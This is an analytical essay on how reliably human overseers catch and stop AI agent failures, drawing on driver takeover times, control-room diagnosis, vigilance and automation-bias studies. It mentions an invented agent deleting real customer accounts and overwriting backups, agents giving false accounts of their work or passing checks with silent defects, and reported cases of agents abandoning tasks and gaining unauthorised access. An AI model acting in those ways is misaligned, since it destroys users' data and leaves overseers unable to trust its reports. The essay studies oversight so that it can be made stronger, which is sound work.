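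In chemical engineering, Bridges and colleagues usually build in a margin by allowing the operator no more than half of the time available before the harm. If a tank will overflow 40 minutes after its level crosses the alarm limit, the operator's whole response can take at most 20 minutes. For an AI agent, an assessor has to work out the time available and the time needed for each failure.

### Drawing the timelines for an AI action

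Suppose a company tells an AI agent to delete test accounts from a customer database, and the agent starts deleting real customers' accounts. The times below are invented.

| Minutes after the alert | The agent | The overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Is deleting real accounts; a monitor sends an alert | Is busy with other work |
| 4 | Keeps deleting | Sees the alert and opens the log |
| 10 | Keeps deleting | Realises that the accounts are real |
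| 11 | Has commands still queued | Presses stop |
| 12 | Overwrites the last good backup | Waits for the queue to clear |
| 13 | Stops | |

The overseer had 12 minutes to prevent the data loss but needed 13. The overseer pressed stop after 11 minutes, but the queued commands kept running and the data was lost. An assessor who measured the time needed only up to the button press would have passed this safeguard.

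Timing starts when a sign becomes visible, whether or not anyone is looking, so the four minutes before the overseer saw the alert count as time needed. Without an alert, noticing alone can take a whole day if someone reads the logs each morning.

Assessors need to estimate the time available and the time a person needs separately for each failure. If an agent emails customer records to an outsider, the first message does the harm and leaves no time to respond, so only a person who approves messages before they are sent could prevent it. A weakness that the same agent writes into code may do no harm for weeks, until the company releases the software. An overseer who only reviews the agent's work afterward could therefore count as a safeguard against the weakness but not against the email.

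### How quickly drivers take over

The best-studied human response of this kind is a driver's takeover from an automated car. Drivers must watch the road throughout with Level 2 automation, but at Level 3 they may do something else until the car signals them to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of Level 2 automation and higher, with 4,556 participants. It measured take-over time from the signal, or from the road event that required a takeover, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press.

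The pooled data consist of 520 average times, one for each experimental condition. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest is an outlier. Ayoub, Du and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same data in *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* and found no other average above 8.7 seconds. The longest time matches an experiment in which drivers got a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds on average. In another experiment, drivers who only had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds.

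Many of the studies changed one condition and held the rest constant. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long warning instead of short | +1.35 s | Six or more studies |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s | Six or more studies |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Five or fewer |
| Other traffic present | +0.49 s | Five or fewer |
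| Hands-free visual task, such as reading | +0.29 s | Six or more studies |
| Driver can anticipate the request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Six or more studies |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer |

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, which is why the top row may look backwards. In one experiment, the average takeover time rose from 2.10 seconds with a 5-second warning to 2.89 with a 7-second one. The effect seems to level off, since another experiment found averages of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds for warnings of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds. Measured takeover times therefore reflect how urgent the situation seems as well as how fast people can move. A quick average under a short warning is weak evidence that the warning was long enough, because hurried drivers also tend to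 take over badly.

Two of the other rows matter for AI. Serious AI failures should be rare, so an overseer will usually be like a driver taking over for the first time, who is a second slower than one who has just done it. A silent dashboard alert is also like a visual-only request, which drivers respond to more slowly.

Almost all of this evidence comes from simulators; only five of the 129 studies used a real car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) compares the pooled results with 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and the overall average was 1.14 seconds, less than half the pooled figure. Simulator results can therefore be far from what happens on the road, but the comparison doesn't establish that people react faster there, since the drivers, cars and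 situations probably differed too.

### Taking the wheel and taking control

Liang and colleagues found that some researchers measure the time a driver needs up to the first physical sign of readiness, such as hands returning to the wheel, and others up to the first deliberate control of the car. A driver can have both hands on the wheel without knowing why they need to take over. The time to get physically ready hardly varies between situations, perhaps because it is largely a reflex. The time to deliberate control varies more, and Liang and colleagues use that definition.

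Even so, researchers usually detect deliberate control from the car's instruments, for example when the wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent. A startled driver can pass either threshold without understanding the situation. Many experiments give distracted drivers 7 seconds of warning, but in one of the first to do so, drivers had low awareness of the situation. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the pooled analysis, also caution in their 2020 lecture *Transition from automated to manual driving* that the analysis covered how long drivers took to take over, but not how well they did it.

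After the first input, a driver still has to steer or brake to avoid the hazard. Liang and colleagues call the time left for this the takeover buffer. From ten experiments that recommended a warning time, they calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. On average, then, drivers made their first input in less than a third of the recommended time.

In their own simulator experiment, reported in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) found a similar figure. They gave 57 drivers a 7-second warning of a collision ahead, at three traffic densities and with memory tasks of three difficulty levels. Safety and comfort were best with a buffer of about 5 to 6 seconds. In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, came closer to a collision and felt more pressed for time, although the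 warning was the same length. Mercedes-Benz gives drivers 10 seconds on the road. A longer warning isn't always better, because a driver who sees no danger yet may dismiss the request to take over as a false alarm.

Evidence from ordinary driving also shows that danger can keep growing after the driver acts. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers supervising Level 2 systems. The drivers mostly decided for themselves when to step in, so the recordings can't be used to measure takeover time. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5 percent of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five.

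The reason is partly arithmetic. If a car is 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver then brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the car in front holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 25 metres before the speeds match. The driver avoids the crash with 5 metres to spare, but the time to collision falls for most of the manoeuvre. Wang and Zhou estimate that the danger passed within five seconds in about three-quarters of the closing cases, with a median of 2.1 seconds. An assessor should stop timing when the danger has passed, as in the database example, where the agent stopped two minutes after the overseer clicked.

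### Why an average cannot serve as a time budget

If a carmaker allowed drivers the average takeover time, a large share of them would be late. Takeover times are skewed, with most drivers fairly quick and a few very slow. Martens and Zhang write, "Collisions are outliers in the TOT [takeover time] distribution". The pooled data can't show these outliers directly because each of the 520 values is a group average.

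A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, is a convenient way to estimate the slow tail. Take a median of 2.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The share of drivers who are late at time *t* is the part of a standard bell curve that lies beyond

ln(*t* / 2.5) / 0.5

At 5 seconds this comes to 1.39, and about 8 percent of drivers would need longer. At 10 seconds it comes to 2.77, and about 0.3 percent would need longer. The average of this distribution is 2.8 seconds, so allowing only that much time would leave 40 percent of drivers late.

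On the same curve, the budget must be 4.7 seconds for 90 percent of drivers to respond in time, and 8.0 seconds for 99 percent. The car standard's C2 and C1 classes are based on the same percentages, but they require drivers to avoid the harm. These budgets cover only the start of the response, so the buffer must be added to them.

The share of people who are late depends heavily on the assumed spread. If the spread is 0.7 instead of 0.5, with the same median, 16 percent are late at 5 seconds. At 10 seconds, 2.4 percent are late, more than eight times the share at a spread of 0.5. Liang and colleagues list averages and standard deviations for 28 conditions in three simulator studies. If those times are log-normal, the logarithmic spreads run from about 0.26 to 0.56, so 0.5 is towards the cautious end for a simulator. Zhang and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.82 between the average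 and the spread in seconds. A distraction that slows the typical driver will therefore usually delay the slowest drivers by more.

For an AI system, the time available is uncertain too, since an agent may reach the irreversible step sooner on one run than on another. If both times are log-normal and unrelated, an assessor can combine them. The chance of being late is the part of the bell curve beyond

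ln(median time available / median time needed) / √(spread needed² + spread available²)

Suppose an overseer typically needs 6 minutes and typically has 20, and both spreads are 0.8. The overseer would be late about 14 percent of the time, despite typically having more than three times as long as needed. With a fixed deadline of 20 minutes, the overseer would be late less than 7 percent of the time. The 14 percent rate is already worse than the one-in-ten failure rate that a chemical plant may claim for an operator, and it does not include decisions that are made in time but are wrong.

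### Control rooms: minutes to reach a diagnosis

Other evidence comes from nuclear control rooms, where the main task is to work out what has gone wrong. Bridges and colleagues cite figures from a 1983 handbook by Alan Swain, a pioneer of human reliability analysis. Control room staff have a 90 percent chance of diagnosing the fault correctly if they have at least 10 minutes, and a 99 percent chance if they have 40 minutes.

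A control room crew therefore needs four times as long to reach 99 percent reliability as to reach 90 percent. In the driver example, the same improvement took only 1.7 times as long. The crew also takes much longer to respond in the first place. If an AI overseer's task resembles diagnosis, a little extra warning will justify less credit for human intervention than the driving research might suggest.

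Swain's figures look more exact than they are. Weston, Whitehead and Graves (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, report that the handbook's curve of reliability against time came mainly from expert opinion. They first tried to improve on it by having instructors and operators judge how hard various faults were to recognise and evaluate. The judgments were inconsistent and had little or no relation to how long crews took in a simulator. Weston and colleagues then dropped the ratings, grouped similar actions and fitted ten separate curves to simulator times. Someone who sets an AI overseer's deadline by asking colleagues how difficult the alerts look may be repeating the approach that failed.

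Curves fitted to measured times can also overlook wrong diagnoses. In a comparison of methods for estimating human error, the NRC examined one that uses simulator data to calculate the chance that a crew hasn't responded by a given time. In practice, the method assumes that a crew will always reach the right diagnosis if it has enough time, and it doesn't explicitly deal with a crew that acts on a wrong one. Its developers added a separate method, based on causes such as poor training or displays, partly to check cases where the time curve gave very low failure rates.

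A simpler worksheet shows how much credit analysts may give for time. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a training course for the NRC, start from a 1 percent chance that a diagnosis fails and multiply it according to the time available:

| Time available for diagnosis | Multiplier | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | none | 100% |
| About two-thirds of the usual time | 10 | 10% |
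| The usual time | 1 | 1% |
| Up to twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| More than twice the usual time, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.01% |

Bridges and colleagues adapted this worksheet for chemical plants and gave much less credit for ample time. Their version divides the failure rate by between 2 and 10, while Kelly and Boring's divides it by 100.

A missing or misleading display multiplies the failure rate by 50, so a crew with the usual amount of time would fail in half of its attempts. With ample time, the multipliers give the strange result that the same crew would fail only once in 200 attempts. That may be reasonable if people can use the extra time to check other instruments. But it would be a mistake to apply it to someone whose only information is an AI agent's own false account of its work, because spending longer on that account would not correct it.

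More recently, the NRC has developed a method that includes a model of uncertainty about time. Its error rates still come from a panel of experts, and it assumes trained control room crews making the responses that the plant requires.

### Which figures suit someone overseeing AI

The evidence that applies depends on the overseer's task. The driving figures suit someone who gets a clear signal and makes a practised response, like the crane driver in the British nuclear guide. A person reviewing an AI agent's actions usually has to open a log, work out what the agent was trying to do and judge whether that was legitimate. The relevant evidence for this kind of diagnosis comes from control rooms.

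Even the control room figures may be too optimistic for most AI reviewers. Licensed crews train together on simulated faults, follow written procedures and use instruments designed for the job. A software engineer who gets an alert about an unfamiliar agent may have none of this. Some alerts will be easier to diagnose than a reactor fault, such as a command to delete a database that nobody asked the agent to touch. The safer conclusion from the nuclear work is that diagnosis takes minutes, and sometimes much longer. An AI risk rating shouldn't use Swain's percentages as if they had been measured on AI reviewers.

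Software can do a lot in the minutes a person needs to intervene. If an agent takes one consequential action every ten seconds, it will take 78 in the 13 minutes the overseer in the database example needs to stop it. Twenty copies will take 1,560. Conventional trading software can be far faster. Knight Capital's faulty code averaged nearly 1,500 orders a second, so it would have sent almost 900,000 during 10 minutes of diagnosis.

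AI developers have disclosed delays much longer than a few minutes. Anthropic took three days to notice that its agents had abandoned their task, and about seven months to find January's unauthorised access. Neither case began with an alert, so these figures measure time to discovery and are little evidence of how fast staff respond to a warning. They are still the right figures for the timeline of a failure that sets off no alarm.

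A company can shorten the time needed by letting overseers stop an agent before they diagnose the problem. This works only if stopping is harmless and managers accept that some stops will be unnecessary. Otherwise overseers will investigate first, even if the procedure allows them to stop the agent immediately, and the assessor should include the time for diagnosis in the time needed.

The company can also lengthen the time available by making the agent wait for approval before any step it can't undo. The reviewer then has as long as the work can wait, so the limit becomes how many requests one person can examine properly rather than how fast they can respond.

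The company should measure how quickly its own staff respond to alerts that people must answer while the agent keeps running. For each alert, it can log when the monitor raised it, when someone opened it, when they decided, when they sent the stop command and when the agent's last action finished. Chemical plants already run simple tests of this kind. Bridges and colleagues describe drills at three companies in which a supervisor handed an operator a card naming an alarm and timed the response. Average times for the different alarms ranged from 2.2 to 7.0 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes, and nobody was late. But because the supervisor handed over the card, the drills did not test whether the operator would have noticed the alarm.

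An AI company's drills should send alerts through the normal channel, without warning, at night and at weekends as well as in working hours. An alert that nobody answers should count as late, because leaving it out for lack of a response time would make the overseers look faster than they are. The company should compare the time available with a figure that nearly all responses beat, such as the 99th percentile, which takes several hundred drills to estimate. With only twenty results, it can report its slowest response but not a reliable 99th percentile.

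## Estimating whether the person will notice a failure

The chemical plants' drills timed operators who already knew about the alarm. An AI overseer often has to notice a failure without being alerted, and extra time doesn't help if they miss it. An assessor therefore needs to estimate the miss rate, which is the share of failures the overseer doesn't notice while there is still time to act. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that the miss rate rises during a long watch. It also rises when failures are rare and when a machine has been doing the checking reliably.

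### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers hunting for German submarines missed more blips on their screens as a patrol went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock-like display whose hand occasionally moved two steps instead of one. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, reports that detections fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session. In later studies of many tasks, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

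Watchers also miss many signals at the start. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces results from three laboratories where signals came about 30 times an hour. In two of them, people caught around 70 percent of the signals at first and just over 50 percent by the end. In the third, the rate fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent.

Researchers still disagree about why watchers start to miss more signals. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, become more reluctant to report a doubtful one, or simply stop looking for a while. The false alarm rate helps distinguish the first two explanations. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of an agent's bad actions and wrongly flags 10 percent of its good ones. Signal detection theory treats the evidence from good and bad actions as two overlapping bell curves, with a threshold above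 which the reviewer reports a problem. If only the threshold rises, a reviewer who now catches 70 percent of bad actions will wrongly flag about 2 percent of good ones. If the reviewer catches 70 percent but still wrongly flags 10 percent, they have become less able to tell good actions from bad.

Tired and reluctant reviewers need different remedies. A tired reviewer needs a break, but a reluctant one may have learned that colleagues resent false alarms.

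Detection doesn't always decline over time. In some experiments, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours, and their detection hardly fell, though they still missed many signals. In another, people watching three displays got worse almost from the first signal. Detection may or may not decline when people watch a dashboard that shows many AI agents at once, so a company should test its own dashboard.

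### Rare failures

An agent's finished work stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on, so the reviewer doesn't have to catch a signal before it disappears. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction for breast screening, where perhaps three or four women in every thousand have cancer and the image stays in view for as long as the radiologist wants.

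The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues established that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50 percent to 1 percent, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that this happens because searchers look at fewer of the objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, and require stronger evidence before they report anything. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect in trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards.

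The frequency of each kind of target also matters. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* analysed millions of searches in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Someone overseeing an AI who catches ordinary coding errors every day may therefore still be poor at catching an unauthorised data transfer that happens once a year. An assessor can't use the miss rate for common errors to estimate the miss rate for rare ones.

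Two studies are more encouraging. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that many of these misses are hasty responses that people correct if they get the chance. A company could give reviewers that chance by making the agent wait a minute or two before acting on an approval, so they can withdraw it. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rare-target effect, even in novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. Reviewers may likewise catch rare failures that are obvious, such as an agent deleting a whole database.

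### Silent machines and wrong advice

Most AI overseers work alongside software that also checks for failures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or its lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. The early evidence comes from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), in which 40 people flew a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. For some people the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, and for others the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

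After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it had missed. This happened whether the reliability was low or high, so the experiment shows the danger of constant reliability more than of high reliability. The effect disappeared when people had only to monitor. That is some reason to give a person overseeing an AI no other duties, although Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task and their attention still fell.

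An overseer using an automatic monitor can make two kinds of error. In an omission error, the monitor raises no alert and the person doesn't notice the problem either. In a commission error, the monitor gives a wrong instruction and the person follows it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students each dealt with 100 events in a flight simulation, and half of the students had a monitoring aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Students who had the aid knew that it was fallible and that their gauges and map were always right.

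| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 correct responses | 71.9 correct responses |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 with a wrong instruction | 3.9 instructions followed | No instructions to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct responses | 83.7 correct responses |

The aid helped overall, adding about eleven correct responses on the events it handled well, while about two were lost through omission errors and four through commission errors. But an assessor who wants to credit a person as a backup for the monitor needs the second row. Students missed 41 percent of the events that the aid failed to announce, compared with 3 percent of the same events when they worked without it.

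Distrusting the aid didn't protect the students, who on average thought it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent. So a company that warns its overseers that the AI monitor makes mistakes has not shown that they will look for those mistakes.

Radiologists make both kinds of error. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the right grade.

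| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The drop may overstate the effect of the bad advice, because some of the images might have been harder to grade anyway. Diagnostic Imaging noted as a limitation that the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI.

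A pilot study published in July 2026 made that comparison. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers examine 60 cases alone and then, six weeks later, examine the same cases with a commercial AI tool. The tool failed to mark 14 of the cancers. The typical reader caught 71 percent of these when working alone but only 39 percent when using the tool.

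False marks did no such harm. On 14 healthy cases that the tool wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with the tool, up from 21 percent alone. Many of them may have dismissed the marks, some of which carried low suspicion scores. With only ten readers, these figures are imprecise. Still, the contrast suggests that people who can reject a monitor's false alarms can be misled when it raises no alarm, so an assessor shouldn't take an overseer's success with false alarms as evidence that they will catch what the monitor misses.

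Eye-tracking cameras recorded only slight changes in how the readers looked at the missed cancers. They fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. A company that checks whether reviewers have a file open, or even whether they are looking at it, would have seen almost no difference.

### Programmers supervising coding agents

Recent studies find that programmers also rely on a machine's "all clear". In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers who use software agents. Some found the agents' code difficult to review, so they treated test results as a guarantee that it was correct.

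In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured the harm this habit can cause. They had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, so it broke a less obvious requirement but passed the checks. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

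Participants submitted work that still contained 43 of the 71 scorable silent defects, a miss rate of 61 percent. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Some had misread the evidence, so the 61 percent includes errors of judgment as well as failures to notice. A reviewer with that miss rate reduces risk by a factor of only 1.6.

The time people spent on a task was a better guide than their confidence to whether they had caught the silent defect. They spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of that difference must be the time it took to fix the defect, so a slow review doesn't prove that someone checked carefully. But a very quick approval of a long piece of work is a reason to doubt that anyone checked it.

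A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a failed check, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one (40 and 39 percent). The effect needs a larger test before anyone relies on it.

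These programmers had an unusually bad agent, which made a mistake in two out of three tasks. A good agent fails far less often, and the research on rare targets suggests that its reviewers would miss a larger share of its defects. One regular AI user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But the programmers were working on small laboratory exercises, and most rated themselves as intermediate. Engineers who have to maintain the code may check it more carefully.

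*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, and argues for supervising agents while they run. This would let a person see steps that don't appear in the final output. But the person would have to keep watch, and their attention would decline as Mackworth measured.

### When the system improves

As an AI system becomes more reliable, its overseer is more likely to miss each remaining failure, because failures are rarer and the overseer relies on the system more. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 harmful errors a year and its reviewer misses 20 percent of them. A new version makes only 100 errors a year, but the reviewer, who now seldom sees one, misses 60 percent.

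| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 60% |
| Errors the reviewer stops | 800 | 40 |
| Errors that get through | 200 | 60 |
| Risk-reduction factor | 5 | 1.7 |

The new version is safer because 70 percent fewer errors get through. But the reviewer now reduces errors by a factor of only 1.7, down from 5. An assessor who still used a factor of 5 would expect 20 errors to get through, a third of the true number.

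Tripling is an assumption, but the research makes it plausible. In the baggage task, misses rose fourfold when targets became 50 times rarer, which is a factor of about 2.3 for each tenfold drop in frequency if that factor is constant. Misses rose more steeply among the game players, who missed 8 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time and 73 percent of the very rare ones.

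A smaller improvement could let more errors through. If the new version had only halved the errors, to 500, and the miss rate had still tripled, to 60 percent, 300 would have gotten through instead of 200. But nobody can miss more than 100 percent of errors, so a reviewer who starts by missing 20 percent can get at most five times worse. For that reviewer, any improvement of more than fivefold is certain to reduce the number of errors that get through.

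The harm may still rise if each error does more damage. Companies tend to give a more reliable agent more access and more important work. If each of the 60 errors does four times as much damage as before, together they do more damage than the old 200.

### What helps people notice

Telling people to pay attention does little. The measures with better results change the work itself or show people what they have missed.

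| Measure | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Urging people to be especially attentive | Mackworth | No effect on the decline |
| A 30-second break every 5 minutes | Jenkins (1958) | Markedly smaller decline |
| Automation whose reliability changes every 10 minutes | Parasuraman and colleagues | Substantially better detection after 20 minutes |
| Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback | Wolfe and colleagues | More rare targets found, but more false alarms |
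| Showing people the results of their earlier work | Dissanayake and colleagues | Silent defects caught rose from 28% to 51% |
| Training about automation bias | Skitka | Wrong instructions followed fell from 3.8 to 2.6 out of 6; no effect on omission errors |
| Ordering or prompting people to verify | Skitka | No significant effect |
| Adding a second person | Skitka | No significant effect |

Breaks are the easiest of these to adopt. Mackworth found that half an hour off, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline. Since most of the decline happens within the first half hour, a company whose staff watch agents live could rotate them every 20 or 30 minutes. Rotation doesn't solve the problem of rarity, because failures are just as rare for the new watcher.

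The effect of feedback is harder to interpret. Before the second round, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done, so the improvement from 28 to 51 percent may reflect practice as well as feedback. Participants' confidence barely changed, which means they got better at catching defects but not at knowing when they had missed one.

Planting test cases could make failures less rare for the reviewer. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven measures Wolfe and colleagues tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback increased the detection of rare ones. Slowing people down and having two of them search together did not. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not improve sensitivity over having images screened twice, which hospitals already do. For an AI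 overseer, the extra false alarms that planting causes may be acceptable if stopping the agent causes little disruption. Planted cases also let the company measure the miss rate.

Companies that require two approvals should worry that the second person may add little protection. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs and missed an average of 1.85 of six unannounced events. If two partners each missed three events in ten independently, together they would miss about one in ten, but the experiment found no significant gain from having a partner. This may be partly because the partner also had arithmetic problems to solve, but reviewers in a company have other work too. An assessor should not calculate the credit for two people who watch the same screen and rely on the same monitor as if they caught failures independently.

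Explicit alerts help most with the failures that trigger them. People can then respond to a problem without having to search for it, as when a failed check and a comment showed the programmers what was wrong. Filtering out false alarms before people see them should also help, because it raises the share of real problems among the cases they review. Anthropic does this with the second automated stage before its researchers' weekly review. But nobody examines the real problems that the filter removes by mistake.

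An assessor should therefore estimate two miss rates, one for failures that trigger an alert and one for failures that don't. Suppose a monitor flags 80 percent of an agent's serious errors, and the overseer catches 90 percent of the flagged errors but only 40 percent of the unflagged ones. The overseer then catches 72 percent plus 8 percent, or 80 percent, of all serious errors, and 20 percent get through. An assessor who applied the 90 percent rate to every error would estimate that only 10 percent get through.

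## Judging whether the person can still recognise a wrong answer

An overseer can read every line of an agent's proposed action, with time to stop it, and still approve a mistake. AI progress erodes the ability to recognise mistakes more directly than any other part of human oversight, because more capable systems take on work that fewer people can judge.

To decide how much credit to give human intervention as a safeguard, an assessor needs to know what share of wrong outputs the person rejects. The person's overall accuracy can be high even when this share is low. If an agent is right 95 percent of the time, a reviewer who approves everything is also 95 percent accurate but rejects none of the wrong outputs.

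### How often people reject wrong outputs

Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, measured that share for 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. The programmers looked at short functions, each paired with an AI-written assertion, a line of code that raises an error if a result breaks a stated rule. They had to assume that the function worked and decide whether the assertion described it correctly.

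The programmers recognised 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 either way. As a safeguard, they would roughly halve the risk from wrong assertions, but they would also reject about a quarter of the correct ones. The hardest case was a function that lists the elements two lists have in common. Only 10 percent of the programmers rejected the wrong assertion, which failed whenever an element appeared twice in the first list.

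More experienced programmers did no better. Adding an AI-written comment that explained the assertion didn't help either. When the comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were less accurate than with an exact comment, and more confident than with no comment. An assessor therefore shouldn't raise the credit just because the reviewer is senior or the agent explains its work. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old models. Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the experiment didn't test whether people would find the remaining mistakes any easier to spot.

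*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a much broader test. In it, 416 paid online raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions, such as whether an agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. Three raters voted on each question. Some worked alone and others had help from an AI model. Anthropic's Sonnet offered three possible answers with reasons, while Google's Gemini split the question into parts and often filled in the answers itself.

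| What people judged | Correct without help | Correct with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% (Sonnet) |
| Questions that Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% (Gemini) |
| Detailed plans that were unsafe | 89.7% | 81.2% (Sonnet), 84.9% (Gemini) |

On questions that the models got wrong, raters answered correctly less often when they had AI help, a pattern that resembles automation bias. The comparison is observational, so the help may not explain the whole difference. The raters were not experts, and Shi and colleagues deliberately chose questions that are difficult for AI models.

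The last row shows the most encouraging result for human oversight. Three people voting together without help missed about one unsafe plan in ten, which is the failure rate a chemical plant may claim for an operator. The same kind of group missed more than six in ten of Sonnet's wrong answers, so a single credit for "human review" would obscure the difference between the two tasks.

Experts also struggle to judge the reasoning behind an answer. For *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, several people independently graded the same AI solutions to 18 questions. They agreed 93.7 percent of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7 percent on whether the logic was wrong. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a definite answer, one of them must be mistaken, so the graders' average error rate on the logic was at least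 half of the 33 percent disagreement, or about 17 percent. Some graders knew the topic less well than whoever set the question, as an overseer often will.

Asking reviewers how sure they are is unlikely to reveal that they can no longer recognise a wrong answer. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) gathered scientists' accounts of how they checked AI-written code. About 53 percent of the accounts mentioned running the code, 3 percent automated tests and 2 percent review by another person. The scientists' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to how they checked. It depended more on their confidence in the tool and in their own ability to do the task.

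### When the reviewer is wrong and the AI is right

Reviewers can also reject good work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that specialists had already solved. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The researchers first thought OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several problems wrong. When the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was right in every case where they corrected an error. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

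Here the only cost was a corrected answer key. An overseer with the power to override Astra would have replaced right answers with wrong ones. The results of Shi and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how often that could happen. Sonnet answered 65.3 percent of the questions correctly. Unaided raters were right on 12.7 percent of all questions where Sonnet was wrong, but wrong on 15.5 percent where Sonnet was right. If the raters always had the final say, accuracy would be

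65.3 + 12.7 − 15.5 = 62.5 percent,

which is slightly worse than having no human review. Someone who always knew whom to believe would reach 78 percent. Shi and colleagues tried to get closer to that figure by choosing between the two answers automatically, for example according to who was more confident. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule for each did 0.3 points worse on average than simply using the better of the two sources.

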